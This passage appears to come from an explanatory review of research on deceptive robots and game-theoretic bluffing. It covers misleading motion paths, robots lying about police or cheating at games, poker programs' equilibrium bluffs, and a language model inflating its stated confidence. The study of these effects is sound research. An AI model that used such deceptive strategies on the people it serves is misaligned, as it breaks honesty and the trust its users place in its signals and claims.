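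Another 313 people each saw one of three paths generated by the model. Exaggeration misled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then alternation. Some viewers of the ambiguous path were confident that the robot was heading for one goal, although it was moving straight up the middle. In a further study with 120 people, an exaggerated path also misled people when a real robot arm reached for a bottle.

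Exaggeration deceived Dragan's viewers more effectively than ambiguity, but Rostobaya and colleagues found the reverse in simulation against an equilibrium defender, which knows that the attacker may be deceptive. Dragan's viewers had no reason to expect a trick, and they answered only once. Exaggeration's advantage depends on observers not learning to expect deception.

### Meeting the trick again

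Dragan and colleagues asked six people to reach deceptively for objects on a table. One participant made the same point, avoiding exaggeration because an opponent in a game would become suspicious. Their final study therefore treated the observer as a strategic player. The robot points either to its true goal or to the false one, and the person either trusts the movement or infers the opposite. The person wins by guessing the true goal, and the robot wins otherwise. In the equilibrium of this zero-sum game, the robot points to its true goal half the time.

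The study had 51 participants, who each faced one of three robots for six rounds. They guessed where the robot was going at the midpoint of each movement, then saw where it went. One robot always exaggerated its movements, another always moved ambiguously, and the third misled people in the first round and then mixed misleading and truthful movements.

In the first round, the two robots that exaggerated fooled everyone, while the ambiguous robot fooled about 40% of people. By the last round, the robot that always exaggerated fooled significantly fewer people than the ambiguous robot did. The mixed strategy caused the most wrong guesses overall.

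People adapted slowly to the constant exaggerator. With two goals, a robot that always points to the wrong one reveals the right one, so someone who noticed this after the first round would make only one mistake in six. But the ambiguous robot fooled people about half the time, and over all six rounds the constant exaggerator's rate was not significantly different.

The success of the mixed strategy is weaker evidence for equilibrium than it appears. The robot happened to mislead people in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and to move truthfully in rounds 3 and 5. Someone who always trusted it would therefore be wrong in four of the six rounds, while someone who tossed a coin would be wrong in three on average. People did worse than chance because they kept trusting the robot in a sequence where it misled them more often than not.

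A person can learn nothing from a robot that lies exactly half the time. Trusting it always, never or half the time gives the same expected score, so any pattern of guesses is a best response. Such a robot can avoid being predicted, but its success does not show that people play the equilibrium. Dragan and colleagues expected trust to settle at around 50% over a longer series, but six rounds were too few to show whether it would.

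Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, extended the encounters to 20 rounds. Their simulated robot could take an exaggerated, alternating, ambiguous or direct path. In some versions of the deceptive paths, the robot turned to the other target at the last moment. The direct path was truthful, but they expected it to mislead people who had already seen the exaggerated path, because the two begin the same way.

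Sixty people aged 18 to 25 took part. For half of them, the robot chose among the four types of path at random. For the others, the robot was adaptive: it became less likely to choose a type it had just used and more likely to choose one it had used less. Participants moved a slider continuously between the two targets, and their error was the slider's average distance from the true target. Both robots deceived people about equally well for the first four rounds. From the fifth round on, people made significantly larger errors with the adaptive robot.

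Average error with the adaptive robot was 0.57 in the first round and between about 0.47 and 0.54 in later rounds. Leaving the slider in the middle would always give an error of 0.5, so even after 20 rounds people had gained almost nothing by watching the robot.

The adaptive robot's success is surprising in game-theoretic terms. Ayub and colleagues favoured it because, over a short series, it used the four paths more evenly than random choice did. But using the paths evenly does not make the next one harder to predict. A sophisticated opponent who knew the rule could treat a repeat of the last path as unlikely, whereas choosing at random with equal probability gives no such clue. Yet the adaptive rule worked better against these participants, perhaps because they expected the robot to repeat itself or found a familiar path easier to recognise.

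Ayub and colleagues did not model the person as a strategic player, and neither robot adjusted to anyone's guesses. Choosing randomly among four paths is not necessarily the equilibrium strategy, because some paths reveal more than others. The experiment compares two rules for varying a trick, but does not show how either would compare with an equilibrium strategy.

### Whether people see a trick or a fault

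A robot's reputation suffers only if people notice the deception and blame the robot for it. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people compete with a robot arm to grab the bottle it was reaching for. The arm moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven people thought it had misled them on purpose, two thought a programmer had designed that particular movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons.

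After the deception, people rated the robot as a better adversary but trusted it less. They also rated it as more engaging, but this rise was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rise in perceived intelligence was not significant even before the correction. One person's trust did not fall, because the robot had broken no rule. Others agreed that it had played fairly but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them.

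If people mistook a robot's deception for a mechanical quirk, the robot would have less incentive to be honest in repeated encounters. In the earlier example of a robot and a customer, honesty is the robot's better choice when the next round counts at least 0.8 times as much as the present one. If only seven customers in twelve blamed the robot and the rest trusted it as before, that threshold would rise to about 0.87. In practice, customers who suspect a fault may also rely on the robot less.

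Repeated encounters may make a robot's intention more obvious. After 20 rounds of a game, all the participants whom Ayub and colleagues asked said that the adaptive robot had moved intentionally. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its intelligence at 6.8 and its entertainment value at 6.1, but their trust in it at 2.2. These ratings come only from people who played against the adaptive robot, so they do not isolate the effect of its strategy.

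Hiding an ability can also make a robot seem intentional. In *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?* (Terada and Ito, 2011), people played a Japanese children's game similar to "red light, green light" with a robot. The robot chanted and moved slowly at first, so that players would think it could go no faster, and then suddenly sped up. The change made people feel deceived. In the version published in 2010, which had 20 participants, people also found the robot's movement less predictable.

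The slow start resembles that of the fast attackers in the turret game, which hide their speed until the turret has committed itself. But Terada and Ito studied whether people would treat the robot as having intentions. They used the player's expectations to create a surprise and did not model the player as a strategic opponent, so the experiment does not test when a robot should reveal its speed.

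*Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reviews other experiments, which suggest that people judge false words more leniently than false actions. In a study by Elaine Short and colleagues, 73 students played rock-paper-scissors with a robot. They tended to call it cheating when the robot changed its gesture after seeing theirs, but more often thought it had made a mistake when it announced the wrong result. Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging.

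People also respond to a robot's past behavior. In a memory game with 37 participants, those who received wrong suggestions were less willing to accept later suggestions. In another study, 14 adults entrusted fewer tokens to a robot after it denied its mistake and blamed them for it. These results fit the basic assumption of reputation models, but they don't show that people weigh a robot's motives as Sobel's traveller does, because the participants might have become equally wary of an honest robot that was often wrong.

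A robot's false claim can be effective when people believe that the robot knows more than they do. In a driving simulation, a robot lied about the presence of police, and 45% of the 20 in-person participants and 31% of the 341 online participants did as it asked. Participants' trust fell when they learned of the lie, whichever apology the robot offered.

Deception meant to help people had mixed effects. Shim and Arkin's robot praised 34 people, whose average age was 69, during a physical and mental task, even when they were doing badly. The praise did not improve their performance, but they found the task less demanding, which supports the idea that a robot's lie can benefit the listener.

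### Bluffing by calculation

Poker programs have tested equilibrium deception far more thoroughly, since the players are skilled, the interests are opposed and the hands number in the thousands. Suppose that the pot contains 100 chips, and that a player who holds either a winning or a losing hand bets another 100. The opponent can call, risking 100 to win 200, or fold. If a share b of these bets are bluffs, the opponent is indifferent when

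200b = 100(1 − b), so b = 1/3.

A bluff gains 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, so the opponent should call half the time. As with the guard robots, how often each player bluffs or calls depends on the other player's payoffs. A full game of poker has too many situations to solve by hand, but a computer can approximate an equilibrium.

In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). Libratus had learned by playing against itself, and it recalculated its strategy during the later stages of each hand. It bluffed because the best strategy it could find included betting on some poor hands. It did not need to read its opponents' faces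 or estimate how easily they could be fooled.

An exact equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average, provided the players take turns in each position. Libratus only approximated such a strategy, but the professionals it played compared notes between sessions and still found no weakness they could exploit for long. Its large winning margin means that they were not playing an equilibrium strategy themselves. A program that looked for its opponents' mistakes might win more against such players, but it would risk exposing itself to a counter-strategy.

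In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against groups of five professionals. It won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Equilibrium strategies offer no comparable guarantee with more than two players, so this result is evidence only that the program's strategy worked against these opponents.

The language model in Arghal and colleagues' confidence game did not calculate an equilibrium. It inflated its confidence less often than the theory predicted, largely because it misjudged how the user would respond. Gneezy's human senders also lied less than selfish players would, but their restraint depended partly on the harm to the receiver. The user in the confidence game was a program, so the experiment does not show how people would treat a machine's claims.

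### Predictions that remain untested with robots

Esposito and colleagues searched two databases in early 2024 and found 16 studies of how deceptive robots affect people, with 2,663 participants in total. One study of how people judge a robot that justifies its actions had 1,565 of these participants. The others had between 14 and 361, often university students. The reviewers did not combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different outcomes. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and found few studies of robots that conceal information by leaving it out.

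The review covers only experiments that explicitly call the robot's behaviour deceptive, so it leaves out some research on competition between people and machines. For example, it omits *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* (Terada and Yamada, 2017), which put people in competition with such agents. The review's 16 studies overlap little with game theory.

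| Prediction | Evidence from people facing robots |
|---|---|
| People who expect efficient movement will follow a misleading path | Strong for first encounters with simple movements |
| A constant trick loses its effect as people learn to expect it | Some, over six rounds |
| Mixing truth and lies prevents people from predicting the robot | Some, from one short sequence |
| False signals reduce later trust | Several small studies, without a test of the equilibrium models |
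| A higher cost of bluffing makes people more trusting but does not reduce bluffing until it ends it | None in the review |
| A better detector can increase bluffing | None in the review |
| A published, binding policy makes occasional bluffs persuasive | None in the review |

Wagner and Arkin's robot trials do not fill these gaps, because the seeker that followed the false trail was another programmed robot.

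The guard-robot game could directly test whether people learn from experience how often weak robots bluff. An experimenter could program weak robots to bluff at a rate of either 40% or 60%. At 40%, an advancing robot has about a 38% chance of being strong, so people who have learned the rate should retreat. At 60%, that chance is about 29%, and they should challenge.

However, an experiment on the effect of a higher bluffing cost would need robots that adapt too. If the robots always bluffed at the equilibrium rate of 50%, people would be indifferent between retreating and challenging, so the theory would not predict which they chose. The experimenter could instead let a learning program or a second person control the robots, and set the weak robot's cost of advancing at 1 in some sessions and 2 in others. In equilibrium, raising the cost from 1 to 2 would leave the bluffing rate at 50% but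 increase retreats from one advance in three to two in three.
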